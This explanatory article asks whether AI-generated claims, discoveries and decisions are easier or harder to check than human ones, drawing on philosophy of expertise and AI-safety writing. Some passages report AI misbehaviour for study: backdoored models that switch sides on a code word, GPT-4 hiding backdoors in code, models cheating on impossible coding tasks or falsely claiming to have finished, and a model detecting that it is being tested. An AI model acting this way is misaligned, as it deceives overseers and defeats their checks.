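# Whether AI-generated claims, discoveries and decisions are easier or harder to check than human ones

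## What makes a claim easy or hard to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write computer code, prove theorems, propose drugs and help decide who gets a loan. Before anyone relies on such work, a programmer, a journal editor, a court or sometimes another program has to judge whether it is right. People disagree about whether AI work is easier or harder to judge than the same work by a human. Some point out that a computation leaves records and that other people can run it again. Others reply that a capable system's bad work can look as good as its good work.

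The producer is the person or AI system that makes a claim, reports a discovery or takes a decision. The evaluator is the person, institution or program that must accept or reject what the producer offers. A claim is true or false. A discovery must be both true and new, so its evaluator must search earlier work as well as test the result. A decision is sound when the facts and the rules that apply justify it, whether or not it turns out well. A bank that lends to a nurse with steady pay and no debts has made a sound decision even if she later defaults.

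### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator can err by accepting a wrong item (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items accepted, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items rejected.

Two evaluators can have the same accuracy but very different false acceptance rates, meaning the share of wrong claims they accept. Suppose a producer offers 1,000 claims, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A lazy evaluator who accepts all of them is correct 900 times, an accuracy of 90%. A careful evaluator rejects 90 of the wrong claims but also 90 of the right ones. That makes 90 plus 810 correct verdicts, which is again 90%. Yet the lazy evaluator's false acceptance rate is 100% and the careful one's is 10%. This difference matters when accepting a wrong claim is dangerous, as it would be if the claims were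 about whether a bridge will stand.

Users of the accepted claims care most about how many of them are wrong, which neither rate measures. The careful evaluator accepts 820 claims, of which 10, or about 1.2%, are wrong. If the producer were wrong half the time, the same evaluator would accept 450 right claims and 50 wrong ones, so 10% of the accepted claims would be wrong even though the evaluator works exactly as well as before. If the producer's mistakes become harder to spot, the false acceptance rate itself also rises, even when the evaluator is just as diligent.

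Quality engineers have long worked with the same two errors. *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, distinguishes consumer risk, where a bad lot of goods passes inspection, from producer risk, where a good lot fails. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the classic example of the American military testing bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but with no testing, bullets might have malfunctioned in battle, so the military tested a random sample from each lot. A larger sample can lower both risks, but it uses up more bullets.

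Checking takes time, money and the scarce attention of people with the right training. One piece of work is easier to check than another if an evaluator can reach a verdict on it using less of these, with the same rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Both error rates have to be held fixed because an evaluator could otherwise avoid the effort entirely by approving everything or refusing everything.

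### Producing an answer and checking it

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a child can check a completed grid by confirming that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that internet encryption depends on puzzles with a much larger gap, where confirming a solution takes a split second and finding one is practically impossible. It also argues that when checking an answer takes far less effort than producing one, an unreliable AI may be acceptable, because the evaluator can discard its failures.

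Computer scientists formalize the idea that checking can be easier than finding by defining two classes of problems, P for those whose solutions are easy to find and NP for those whose solutions are easy to verify. Every problem in P is also in NP, but *The P vs NP problem*, a short introduction, explains that nobody knows whether the two classes are really different. A letter to American Scientist (2006), correcting an article on sudoku, noted that NP contains many easy problems and that nobody yet knows for certain how hard its hard ones are. People commonly find it easier to check a solution than to find one, but nobody has proved that this holds in general, and the difference varies a good deal from task to task.

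*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post on large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), lists some outputs that are easy to check. An evaluator can run a piece of code, pass a formal proof to a proof assistant (a program that checks every step), or click on a web address to see whether it exists. Each of these checks may establish less than the evaluator wants to know. A live web address does not guarantee that the page supports the claim beside it. Code that passes its tests may fail on an input that nobody tried, and according to the post, tests verify larger systems only "to an extent". Proving that a program is correct takes more work than writing it did, according to *please measure verification burden*, a post about using AI to prove programs correct. The same code is therefore harder to check when the evaluator requires a lower false acceptance rate.

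The difficulty of checking a task, compared with doing it, varies widely. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI systems, puts the addition of two 900-digit numbers near the middle of the range, since checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. At the far end are tasks that are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a novel diet takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. According to the essay, people can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for screening a program. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, so part of the work is only moved earlier, which is worthwhile when many answers will go through the same check.

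The essay also proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Part of its evidence is that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is suggestive, but it is subject to a selection effect because, as the essay concedes, tests that are hard to check are less likely to become popular. If the law is even roughly right, AI systems will improve fastest at work that evaluators can already check easily, and progress elsewhere will be slower and harder to see.

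Some claims may be as hard to check as they are to produce. An evaluator can examine the birth rates and assumptions behind a forecast that the world's population will be falling by 2050, but testing the conclusion independently would mean building another forecast, which takes about as much work as the original. The only direct check is to wait. Philosophical theses are hard to check for a similar reason, and no future date will settle them. For example, the thesis that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything has to survive every serious objection. To find out whether it does, an evaluator must look for those objections, which is much of the work of defending the thesis. Warranted acceptance therefore takes a lot of work, although rejection can be easy because one decisive counterexample is enough.

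### Seeing the work and testing the result

Discussions of AI often confuse transparency with verifiability, though both can help an evaluator. Transparency means access to the reasoning, data, code or logs behind a result or, for an AI system, to the model's internals. Verifiability means that the evaluator can check the result itself, with or without that access.

If a stranger offers the combination to a locked bicycle but won't say how he got it, the owner can still check it by trying the lock. A surveyor's valuation of a house that will never be sold is harder to check, even if the surveyor discloses every comparable sale and adjustment, because there will be no sale price to confirm it. The disclosure helps the owner catch an arithmetic error or an unsuitable comparison, but the owner still has to trust that a good method produced a good number. *Asymmetric generation / verification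 costs* notes that courses on differential equations teach techniques without justifying them. A student can still justify a solution by substituting it into the equation, much as the owner tests the combination on the lock.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to its justification. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity therefore depends on the person, since one mathematician may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to count. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow in practice. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies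 his definition to machine learning, where training automatically adjusts more numerical weights than anyone can monitor. The philosopher Claus Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. The graded version is more useful for comparing people and machines, because neither is fully transparent.

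Eric Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, argues that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys' sense, and that people have no access to many of their own brain processes even when they can follow the inputs and outputs. A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis, for example, is not a record of how she reached it. Schliesser still thinks answers are fragile when nobody can survey the steps behind them, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check them. He adds that institutions set up to monitor an opaque process tend to become opaque themselves. A government that creates a bureaucracy to keep track of its population, for instance, then has to keep track of the bureaucracy.

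### How people judge experts they cannot follow

Most people accept most of what they believe about medicine, physics or the economy without checking it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked whether that is rational. In his example, a layman, B, believes a proposition because an expert, A, believes it. B has not done the inquiry and might never become competent to do it. He cannot weigh A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argued that B can still be rational if he has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. B's reasons bear on whether A knows what he is talking about, and the case for the proposition itself is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence for it.

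A patient can check up on a cardiologist by asking other doctors, but as Hardwig observed, the patient is then just relying on more experts. Experts also rely on one another. Scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and looks suspicious. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took about 50 person-years of work on equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data, and one of the groups analysing the results spent about 60 more on roughly a third of them. Hardwig wrote that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was arrived at.

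The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this account was too pessimistic about laypeople's ability to judge experts. He listed five sources of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

Stated reasons give little direct help to a novice who cannot assess the premises. Goldman allowed that the novice may still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and may take this as an indirect sign of greater knowledge. He warned that quick, smooth replies can come from polish, meaning fluency and professional form, whether or not the replies are correct.

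Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Suppose that expert X endorses a hypothesis H, and then expert Y does too. The evidence multiplies the odds in favour of H by

When two checkers, X and Y, both endorse a claim H, the strength of their combined evidence for it is P(X endorses | H true) / P(X endorses | H false) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, H false). The first ratio measures how much more likely X is to endorse the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second measures the same for Y, given that X has endorsed the claim. If X's endorsement makes Y equally likely to endorse the claim whether it is true or false, the second ratio is 1 and Y's endorsement adds no evidence.

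If an expert, X, endorses 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, X's endorsement multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 4, which raises even odds to a probability of 80%. If a second expert, Y, has the same record and works independently, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises to about 94%. But if Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the probability stays at 80%, no matter how many such followers there are. Y's agreement counts only to the extent that Y might have caught X's mistake, either by running a separate experiment or by looking for flaws in X's reasons. Replication by another laboratory is valuable for this reason, and a second copy of an AI model that repeats the first copy's errors would add no evidence.

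Interests can distort an expert's judgement even when the expert is sincere. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Concern for reputation gives a well-regarded scientist a motive to be careful, but it also gives a witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly a motive to keep giving strong testimony for the defence.

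Goldman thought track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice in 2000 could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. A novice can tell that someone who keeps getting such predictions right knows something, even without understanding the astronomy. But using any of the five signs well takes some of the knowledge a novice lacks. An outsider can't easily tell which credentials mean anything, or whether two experts learned their opinion from the same teacher.

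Human claims are far from fully inspected too, so an AI system that nobody can fully inspect is not unusual in that respect. The important difference is that with an AI system, a chain of appeals to authority may not end with a person. Hardwig held that such a chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and in the physics collaboration different people did hold the different pieces. Humphreys acknowledged the parallel between a large team and a large computation but insisted that the sources of opacity are very different, since parts of the computation are inaccessible to everyone.

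In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research take up Hardwig's problem for AI systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. They hold that such a system's outputs can be justified even if the system doesn't understand the truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. They would therefore base trust partly on competence that the system can demonstrate. This is close to Goldman's track record, and it has the same limit for machines as for people, because the record can only cover questions whose answers somebody could check. An evaluator who relies on it for a forecast or a philosophical thesis is assuming that the skill carries over.

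## The case that AI claims can be made easier to check

Often the only way to find out whether a human forecaster's good record will carry over to a new kind of question is to wait. Some researchers think evaluators can do much better with AI. Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of proposals for improving how people form beliefs, gives three reasons. Developers can control what an AI has seen, so they can test it on questions whose answers it hasn't seen. AI makes thorough investigations cheap, which could produce overwhelming evidence on questions that are too expensive to study properly today. And people might eventually have better grounds for believing that an AI is trying to report the truth than they usually have for believing this of each other.

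On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, the researcher Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to politics. He imagined AI systems advising on matters such as the course of a pandemic, with a government and its opponents each able to verify for themselves that the advice was honest. Both men were talking about future systems, and each advantage they describe depends on something an evaluator may lack, such as access to the model or questions with known answers.

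### Asking again with one detail changed

Suppose an official asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and the answer favours OpenAI. Shulman used a case like this to show why officials might doubt AI advice. The official can check for bias by asking again in a new conversation, with a rival's name in place of OpenAI's. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut of the research organisation Forethought, calls this a flip test. The tester changes only the company, ideology or client in a scenario and measures whether the answers favour the model's maker. If the AI recommends light regulation in 70% of 1,000 runs about OpenAI and 45% of 1,000 runs about the rival, the name has made a difference of 25 percentage points.

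A human adviser would remember the first version of the question. Researchers can give different versions to different advisers on a panel, but that measures the panel's average bias and reveals little about the one adviser the government is about to hire.

Developers can also control what a model learns. If its training data stop at the end of 2021, they can ask it what happened in 2022 and compare its answers with the record. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden hoped that somebody would train a competent model without any data from the past 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300, and use it to find out which kinds of reasoning succeed at long-range forecasting. Shulman wondered whether a system trained only on data available in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics.

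It is hard to keep later information out of a forecasting system's data, because the system needs to read the news and newspapers sometimes update old articles after the event. Finnveden reports that one research team handled this by allowing only a few websites whose articles were easy to date, which cut its system off from most of the web. Wrongly excluding an old article does little harm because the model just has less to read, but wrongly including a later one can give away the answer. An experiment reaching back a century or more would probably also need artificial training text, because too little survives from the period, and the models that wrote this text would have been trained on information about later events.

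All of this requires access to the model. An evaluator who receives a single written answer cannot rerun anything, and one who uses a public service may find that the operator has changed the model between tests. Without knowing what was in the training data, an evaluator cannot tell whether a high score reflects skill or memory. Even with full access, a flip test only finds errors that depend on the detail it changes, so a model that underestimates construction costs by a third for every client will pass a test that changes only the client.

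### Sources, steps and logs

An economist writing a forty-page report documents only the claims she expects readers to dispute, because documenting all of them would take weeks. An AI can attach a source or a calculation to every sentence for very little money. Finnveden points to GiveWell, which recommends charities and publishes its research in enough detail for outsiders to spot-check it. He thinks a group using AI could publish such research on many more subjects. He also suggests a model could give a long justification with each answer. If the justification is solid enough, it matters less why the model wrote it. Ideally, a reader could check each step separately and the conclusion would follow if they all held, though Finnveden concedes that this may be infeasible.

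Evaluators can use cheap AI labour too. Forethought sketches a tool that would collect hundreds to tens of thousands of a public figure's past statements and score them against primary sources and later events, at an estimated cost of a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Screening everything somebody reads for misleading rhetoric would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading, and perhaps hundreds. That is too expensive for most individual readers, but it would be cheap for an article with a hundred thousand readers. Goldhaber, in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, adds that AI makes it easier to trace where a claim came from even when records follow no standard format. Shulman expects that a watchdog organisation could eventually check a billion claims.

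These savings only help if somebody checks the steps, and a few spot checks may not be enough. If an argument has 300 steps and three contain errors that would each ruin the conclusion, a reader who checks 30 steps at random has only a 27% chance of finding an error. Another program could check all 300, but then the reader has to trust that program, which must also detect when true statements are misleading. Shulman pointed out that journalists can mislead people by stringing together true statements, and a forecast can mislead in the same way through its choice of comparison countries.

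Software can also log each document an AI opens and each calculation it runs, whereas nobody records a human adviser's informal conversations. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), want audit trails that anyone can inspect, so that people can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. A log has to be complete, and the producer must not be able to alter it. Even then, it may not explain the answer. A list of opened documents only records events, and a model's written reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons it gives may differ from the ones that produced the answer.

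### Scoring thousands of forecasts

Most human experts have little of the track record that Goldman wanted novices to look for, because they make few precise predictions and nobody records the results. An AI can build a longer one because it can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects AI systems to produce most of the questions too. One system would write a question about the next day's news, another would forecast the answer, and a third would determine the correct answer once the news was published.

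The scoring method should reward forecasters for stating what they believe. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, she can expect 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

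A long record gives a much more precise estimate of skill. Suppose an adviser has made 40 yes-or-no forecasts and got 28 of them, or 70%, right. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so her underlying accuracy could be anywhere from 56%, not much better than a coin toss, to 84%, which would be excellent. For an AI with the same success rate over 4,000 forecasts, the margin is about 1.4 points.

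That calculation assumes that the 4,000 questions are independent of each other. Shulman explained why this assumption often fails for the questions governments care about. What happens to one worker next year is largely independent of what happens to another, so a million workers provide a great deal of evidence. But there has been only one world economy, and a single recession affects unemployment, tax revenue and health all at once. If the answers to the 4,000 questions all depend on the same 40 events, the margin of error goes back to about 14 points. These connections also make it hard to keep answers hidden from a model. Shulman noted that training a model on whether there was a recession in 2008 also gives it information about unemployment that year, so the unemployment questions are no longer a fair test.

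Forecasts also can't be checked until their outcomes are known. Finnveden thinks there will be plenty of data for forecasts about tomorrow, and enough for forecasts up to a year ahead to show which styles of reasoning work. For anything further off, he expects no outcomes to train on, so developers will have to rely on human feedback. He would use the medium-term forecasts to test methods, then apply the lessons that people can understand to longer-term ones, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed. A 100,000-word prompt that gets good results for reasons nobody can explain would be a poor guide to the longer term. His plan would give people more reason to trust long-term forecasts, but anyone who relies on a twenty-year forecast would still have to assume that what worked over a year will work over twenty.

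### When rivals get the same answer

Shulman proposes that political opponents check AI systems separately. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model, either an existing one or their own, to predict events accurately. They would then use interpretability techniques, which are methods for examining a model's internal workings, to find out what the model represents as true. Shulman expects their systems to agree, much as geologists of every religion agree about plate tectonics. A voter who didn't understand the science could still be impressed that people with opposite interests had got the same result. A newspaper that now reports only that one party claims something and another denies it could also report the systems' results.

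The value of Shulman's prediction depends on whether the systems make independent errors. Rival teams are good at ruling out deliberate slant, because neither has a reason to copy the other's propaganda, but they are less likely to catch mistakes in the material they both use. If official statistics miss most informal workers, a left-wing model and a right-wing model that both learned from those statistics will agree on the wrong number of jobs. Voters could not tell this agreement from the kind Shulman hopes for.

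Few people could carry out such a check themselves. Finnveden points out that an organisation that develops its own AI might repeat another developer's key experiments or even an entire training run, while someone without the technical background has to rely on track records and endorsements from people they trust. Shulman worries most about the period when one country or company is well ahead. Those behind cannot build anything comparable, and the leader may refuse to hand over its model because its bargaining power depends on it.

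Even if a developer hands over a model, the other side might not be able to verify it, because a model can be trained to behave normally until it meets a code word and then switch sides. Shulman compared this to Microsoft Windows, where Russian or Chinese security agencies could find some of the flaws but never be sure they had found them all. His interviewer suggested that both sides could inspect the training data and retrain the model to confirm that they got the same one. Shulman thought this was too optimistic, because people have planted vulnerabilities even in open-source software. But he thought more records would help, since a cheat might make a mistake in any of them.

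### Training for honesty

If developers could train an AI to be honest and prove they had succeeded, many other checks would matter less. Finnveden says that in some cases this will take significant progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In the meantime, he would like independent evaluators to publish reports on popular systems. The evaluators could estimate what share of a system's statements are clearly false, run lie-detection tests, and check whether it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. They could also check whether it is evasive only on topics where the developer has a commercial interest. *Design Sketches* adds a "pedantic mode", in which a model loses marks for any sentence that a careful reader could take to mean something false.

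A dishonest system might behave well on all of these tests. Shulman therefore proposes training systems to deceive and testing whether they can do it while obeying strict rules of reasoning and reporting. If a capable AI that is trying to lie keeps failing under a set of rules, and an honest one succeeds, an evaluator can rely on the rules without knowing the motives of the AI being evaluated. The rules should be few and simple, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in them.

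Science already has a rule that works somewhat like this. Shulman estimated that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, largely because researchers choose how to present their data after seeing it. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan and commit to publishing it whatever the result, so they don't need to judge whether the scientist is honest. He said these studies replicate about as well as they claim to. His evidence for AI was weaker. He cited an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors (secret ways in for an attacker) in its solutions to programming problems. The researchers tested procedures for getting useful code without letting any backdoors through, and he said they made some incremental progress but didn't fully succeed. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result offers little assurance about far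 more capable models that try to deceive people.

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden applies the same idea to forecasting. One team would make an AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible, and the experimenters would see whether people who received it noticed. If those people made terrible forecasts, Finnveden would conclude that a scheming AI could mislead people about medium-term and long-term questions too.

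### A ministry asks for a forecast

Suppose a labour ministry is considering a subsidy for firms that hire apprentices. It asks an economist and an AI how many more people under 25 will be in work a year after the subsidy starts. Before relying on either answer, it lists the tests it could run.

| Test | The economist | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question without mentioning the answer the minister hopes for | She remembers the first brief | A new session has no memory of it |
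| Ask about an old scheme whose result is known | Works if she has never heard of it | Works if the result was not in the training data |
| Ask for a source for every figure | Takes weeks of paid work | Takes minutes, plus the time to open the sources |
| Find out what went into the answer | Her notes and her recollection | A full log, if the operator provides one |
| Score other forecasts | Perhaps a few dozen, many of them vague | Thousands, though many depend on the same events |
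| Let the opposition check | It hires its own economist | It tests the same AI or pays for another |
| Look for a motive to mislead | Her clients, her career and her answers under questioning | Flip tests, and the interests of the company that built it |

The ministry runs the AI 500 times with the minister's hopes in the brief and 500 times without them. The forecasts average 15,000 extra jobs with the hopes and 12,000 without them, so the ministry knows that including the hopes raised the average by about 3,000. The economist forecasts 9,000. The minister may have influenced her too, but the ministry has no way to measure by how much.

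The ministry doesn't know whether 12,000 is a better forecast than 9,000. If it introduces the subsidy, it will learn how many young people are in work a year later, but not how many would have found jobs anyway. If it drops the idea, nobody will find out what the subsidy would have done. A pilot scheme in randomly chosen towns would give a more direct answer, and it would test the economist's forecast just as well as the AI's. Most of the AI's advantages in the table are better ways of examining the producer, which are most useful when the ministry has no good way to test the result.

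Those advantages also shrink if the ministry has only an ordinary chatbot subscription. Officials could still repeat questions and open sources, but they would have no complete log and could not tell whether the old scheme's result was in the training data. Unlike the chatbot, the economist would also risk their reputation by being wrong.

### Building good tools and getting people to trust them

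Proponents of this view also have doubts. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden argue that as AI takes over more research and programming, anyone who can pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong tools for finding out what is true. They think the hard part will then be getting people to trust the right tools, and ensuring the tools are accurate where accuracy is difficult to verify.

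Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry about ground truth, meaning an independent standard of what the right answer is. Forecasting has one, at least over short periods, so they expect forecasting tools to improve without much trouble and to earn trust through visible records. Conceptual research, such as clarifying a confused idea in philosophy, is the hardest case. People are poor at telling a clarification that helps from one that merely feels satisfying, so a developer who trains a model on their reactions may make it more persuasive instead of more accurate. Developers could use other AI systems as judges, but they would need some assurance that the judges' small errors will shrink over successive rounds of training. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say they have no clear picture of a solution.

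They also worry that people will settle on the wrong tools. A mediocre product that arrives early could win a large following, recommend itself, disparage its competitors and become very hard to replace. Their main remedy is open audits, and they suggest that organisations that can't afford to build such tools could specialise in testing them. But audits have to persuade people who can't follow them. Shulman observed that much of the public cannot tell when scientists have reached a reliable consensus on vaccines, and expected AI to raise the same difficulty. He would have people trusted by each political faction help build and audit the models.

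Finnveden thinks that people who disagree about political questions might still agree now on a method for answering them, because nobody yet knows which side AI will favour in many disputes. He suggests a nonpartisan agency that would use AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for both parties in the US Congress. Agreement would be harder later, because people whose opinions the AI had contradicted would have a motive to deny that it was reliable.

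## The case that AI claims become harder to check

An agency of the kind Finnveden proposes could publish wrong advice even if nobody had built its AI to mislead. Staff would send back drafts with mistakes they noticed, but the mistakes they missed would stay in. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute make this argument about alignment research, much of which AI developers hope to hand over to AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these systems are not scheming, meaning that they don't covertly pursue a hidden goal. They think the research could still look compelling, survive extensive human checks and be catastrophically wrong.

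The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that disaster is more likely to come from "slop" than from scheming. Slop is work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. Abram Demski, in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, found this plausible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes the worry seriously but is more hopeful. He describes several ways that evaluation can fail without scheming. An AI may play to the evaluator's biases, cheat on the test, or produce something the evaluator has no idea what to think of.

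### Mistakes that survive review

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of wrong answers. A producer that submits one wrong answer has a 10% chance of getting it accepted. If it submits 20 different wrong answers and the reviewer's misses are independent, the reviewer has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of catching them all. The chance that at least one is accepted is therefore about 88%, even though the reviewer is equally careful with every answer.

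In practice the reviewer's misses may not be independent. If all 20 versions contain the same mistake, and the reviewer either knows to look for it or doesn't, the chance that at least one version gets through stays at 10%. If they contain five different mistakes, with four versions of each, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Dependence makes a first miss less likely, but once one version has got through, a producer that learns from its results can repeat the mistake and expect it to pass every time.

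Retrying does the most harm on hard questions. Suppose only 1% of a producer's attempts are right, and the reviewer accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer rejects about 89% of attempts, so a producer with a single attempt will usually fail, and everyone will know the question is still open. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, a producer that keeps trying will soon get an answer accepted, but that answer has a 91% chance of being wrong.

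People select in the same way. An economist can run a regression a dozen ways and report the best one, and an author can send a rejected paper to another journal. But an AI can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. Training a model to give answers that people rate more highly may also do some of the selecting before anyone asks it a question. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining mistakes to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. They concede that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch, so the figures are better evidence that models produce false work than that reviewers accept it.

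The same evidence can also be weaker when it comes from a more capable source. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the detective could learn nothing from the detail. Carlsmith adds that a scientist who reviews a colleague's work usually has good evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI.

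Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, describes a similar selection in decisions to release AI systems. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow a release while a problem they understand looks unsolved. They may well allow it while an obscure problem remains open, because they don't know there is a reason to wait. Researchers who solve only the problems that leaders understand may therefore just make the release happen sooner.

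Scientists have always missed some mistakes and have often corrected them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process works well in physics, though less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, they worry that a company might discover its mistake only by releasing a dangerous system. If reviewers miss a bug in a website's checkout page, customers will soon complain. The selection argument is strongest where nobody will report the mistake, or where the first report will come too late.

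### More claims than anyone can review

An AI can write a research report in less time than a specialist needs to read it. Suppose a company's safety team can examine 20 reports a week, one in five reports is wrong, and the team misses 10% of the wrong ones. When people write 20 reports a week, four are wrong and the team lets through an average of 0.4. AI systems then raise the output to 200 reports, of which 40 are wrong. If the team gives each report a tenth of the time and now misses half of the wrong ones, it lets through 20 a week. That is fifty times as many as before, because there are ten times as many wrong reports and the team misses five times the share of them.

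The team could instead read 20 reports properly and ignore the rest, but then the company would get little benefit from the AI. It could also check a random sample, as the American military did with bullets. But the team will only find the mistakes it can recognise, so if it recognises half of them, it will estimate that 10% of the reports are wrong when 20% are. An army can also tolerate a few bad bullets in a lot, whereas the safety of a whole system may depend on a single wrong report.

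The 50% in this example is an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues predict that reviewers will come under pressure to work quickly and will miss more, but they have not measured this effect. The obvious remedy is to have AI systems do the reviewing as well.

### Reasoning the evaluator cannot follow

Reviewers of human work know roughly which mistakes to expect, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems will make some that no person would. For example, an AI might write a test of whether another model is scheming and save it in a file with "scheming test" in its name. If the other model can see the name, it can detect that it is being tested, which makes the result worthless. A reviewer who noticed the problem could fix it in seconds, but might not think to look at the file's name.

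Other work may be beyond the reviewer because it uses concepts that people don't have or rules of thumb that the AI learned from more data than anyone could read. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of casual online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, even if someone broke the task into small pieces and AI systems debated the considerations in front of them. String theorists might be in the same position if an AI did string theory far better than they do. Carlsmith thinks it would be substantially easier to evaluate AI research at the level of the best human experts, which is all he thinks is needed at first.

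He also thinks the difficulty depends on the subject. People have a fairly good record of judging work in physics, biology and mathematics because they can use experiments and formal methods such as proof, and he expects them to judge much AI research the same way. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some of the thinking behind AI safety. People can only judge these claims by thinking and arguing about them, and they have often kept disagreeing.

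A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that experiments need conceptual work too. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, one of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Both results were repeatable, so repeating the experiments would not have shown which was right. The reader thought one experiment relied on an unstated and false assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that once somebody has suggested an explanation, such as the chemical clearing from the gap between cells before the cells reabsorb it, an experiment can probably test it. Even if he is right, someone still has to notice the hidden assumption before an evaluator can test it.

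*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, by Wei Dai, argues that bad philosophy is much harder to recognise than a badly drawn hand. Early image generators often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Anyone could see these mistakes, so developers could quickly tell whether they were solving the problem, and Dai later noted that the hands had become much better. One commenter replied that the problem is general, since an AI might equally recommend economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai answered that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but he was less sure that people could recover from philosophical mistakes, for instance if they used AI to make their present values permanent.

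Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that humans presumably know many things about philosophy, and that AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets them know these things. This is a reason to think AI could become good at philosophy, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out that it had. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* raises the same worry as Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, that training could make an AI more persuasive without making it more accurate, but it describes AI help as promising for philosophical arguments in the form of proofs.

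Carlsmith proposes studying the problem by experiment. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and measure whether help from AI improves their judgement. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Both tests would be informative, but in the first, researchers can plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of, and the selection argument implies that AI mistakes will tend to be of other kinds.

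### Checkers that miss the same mistakes

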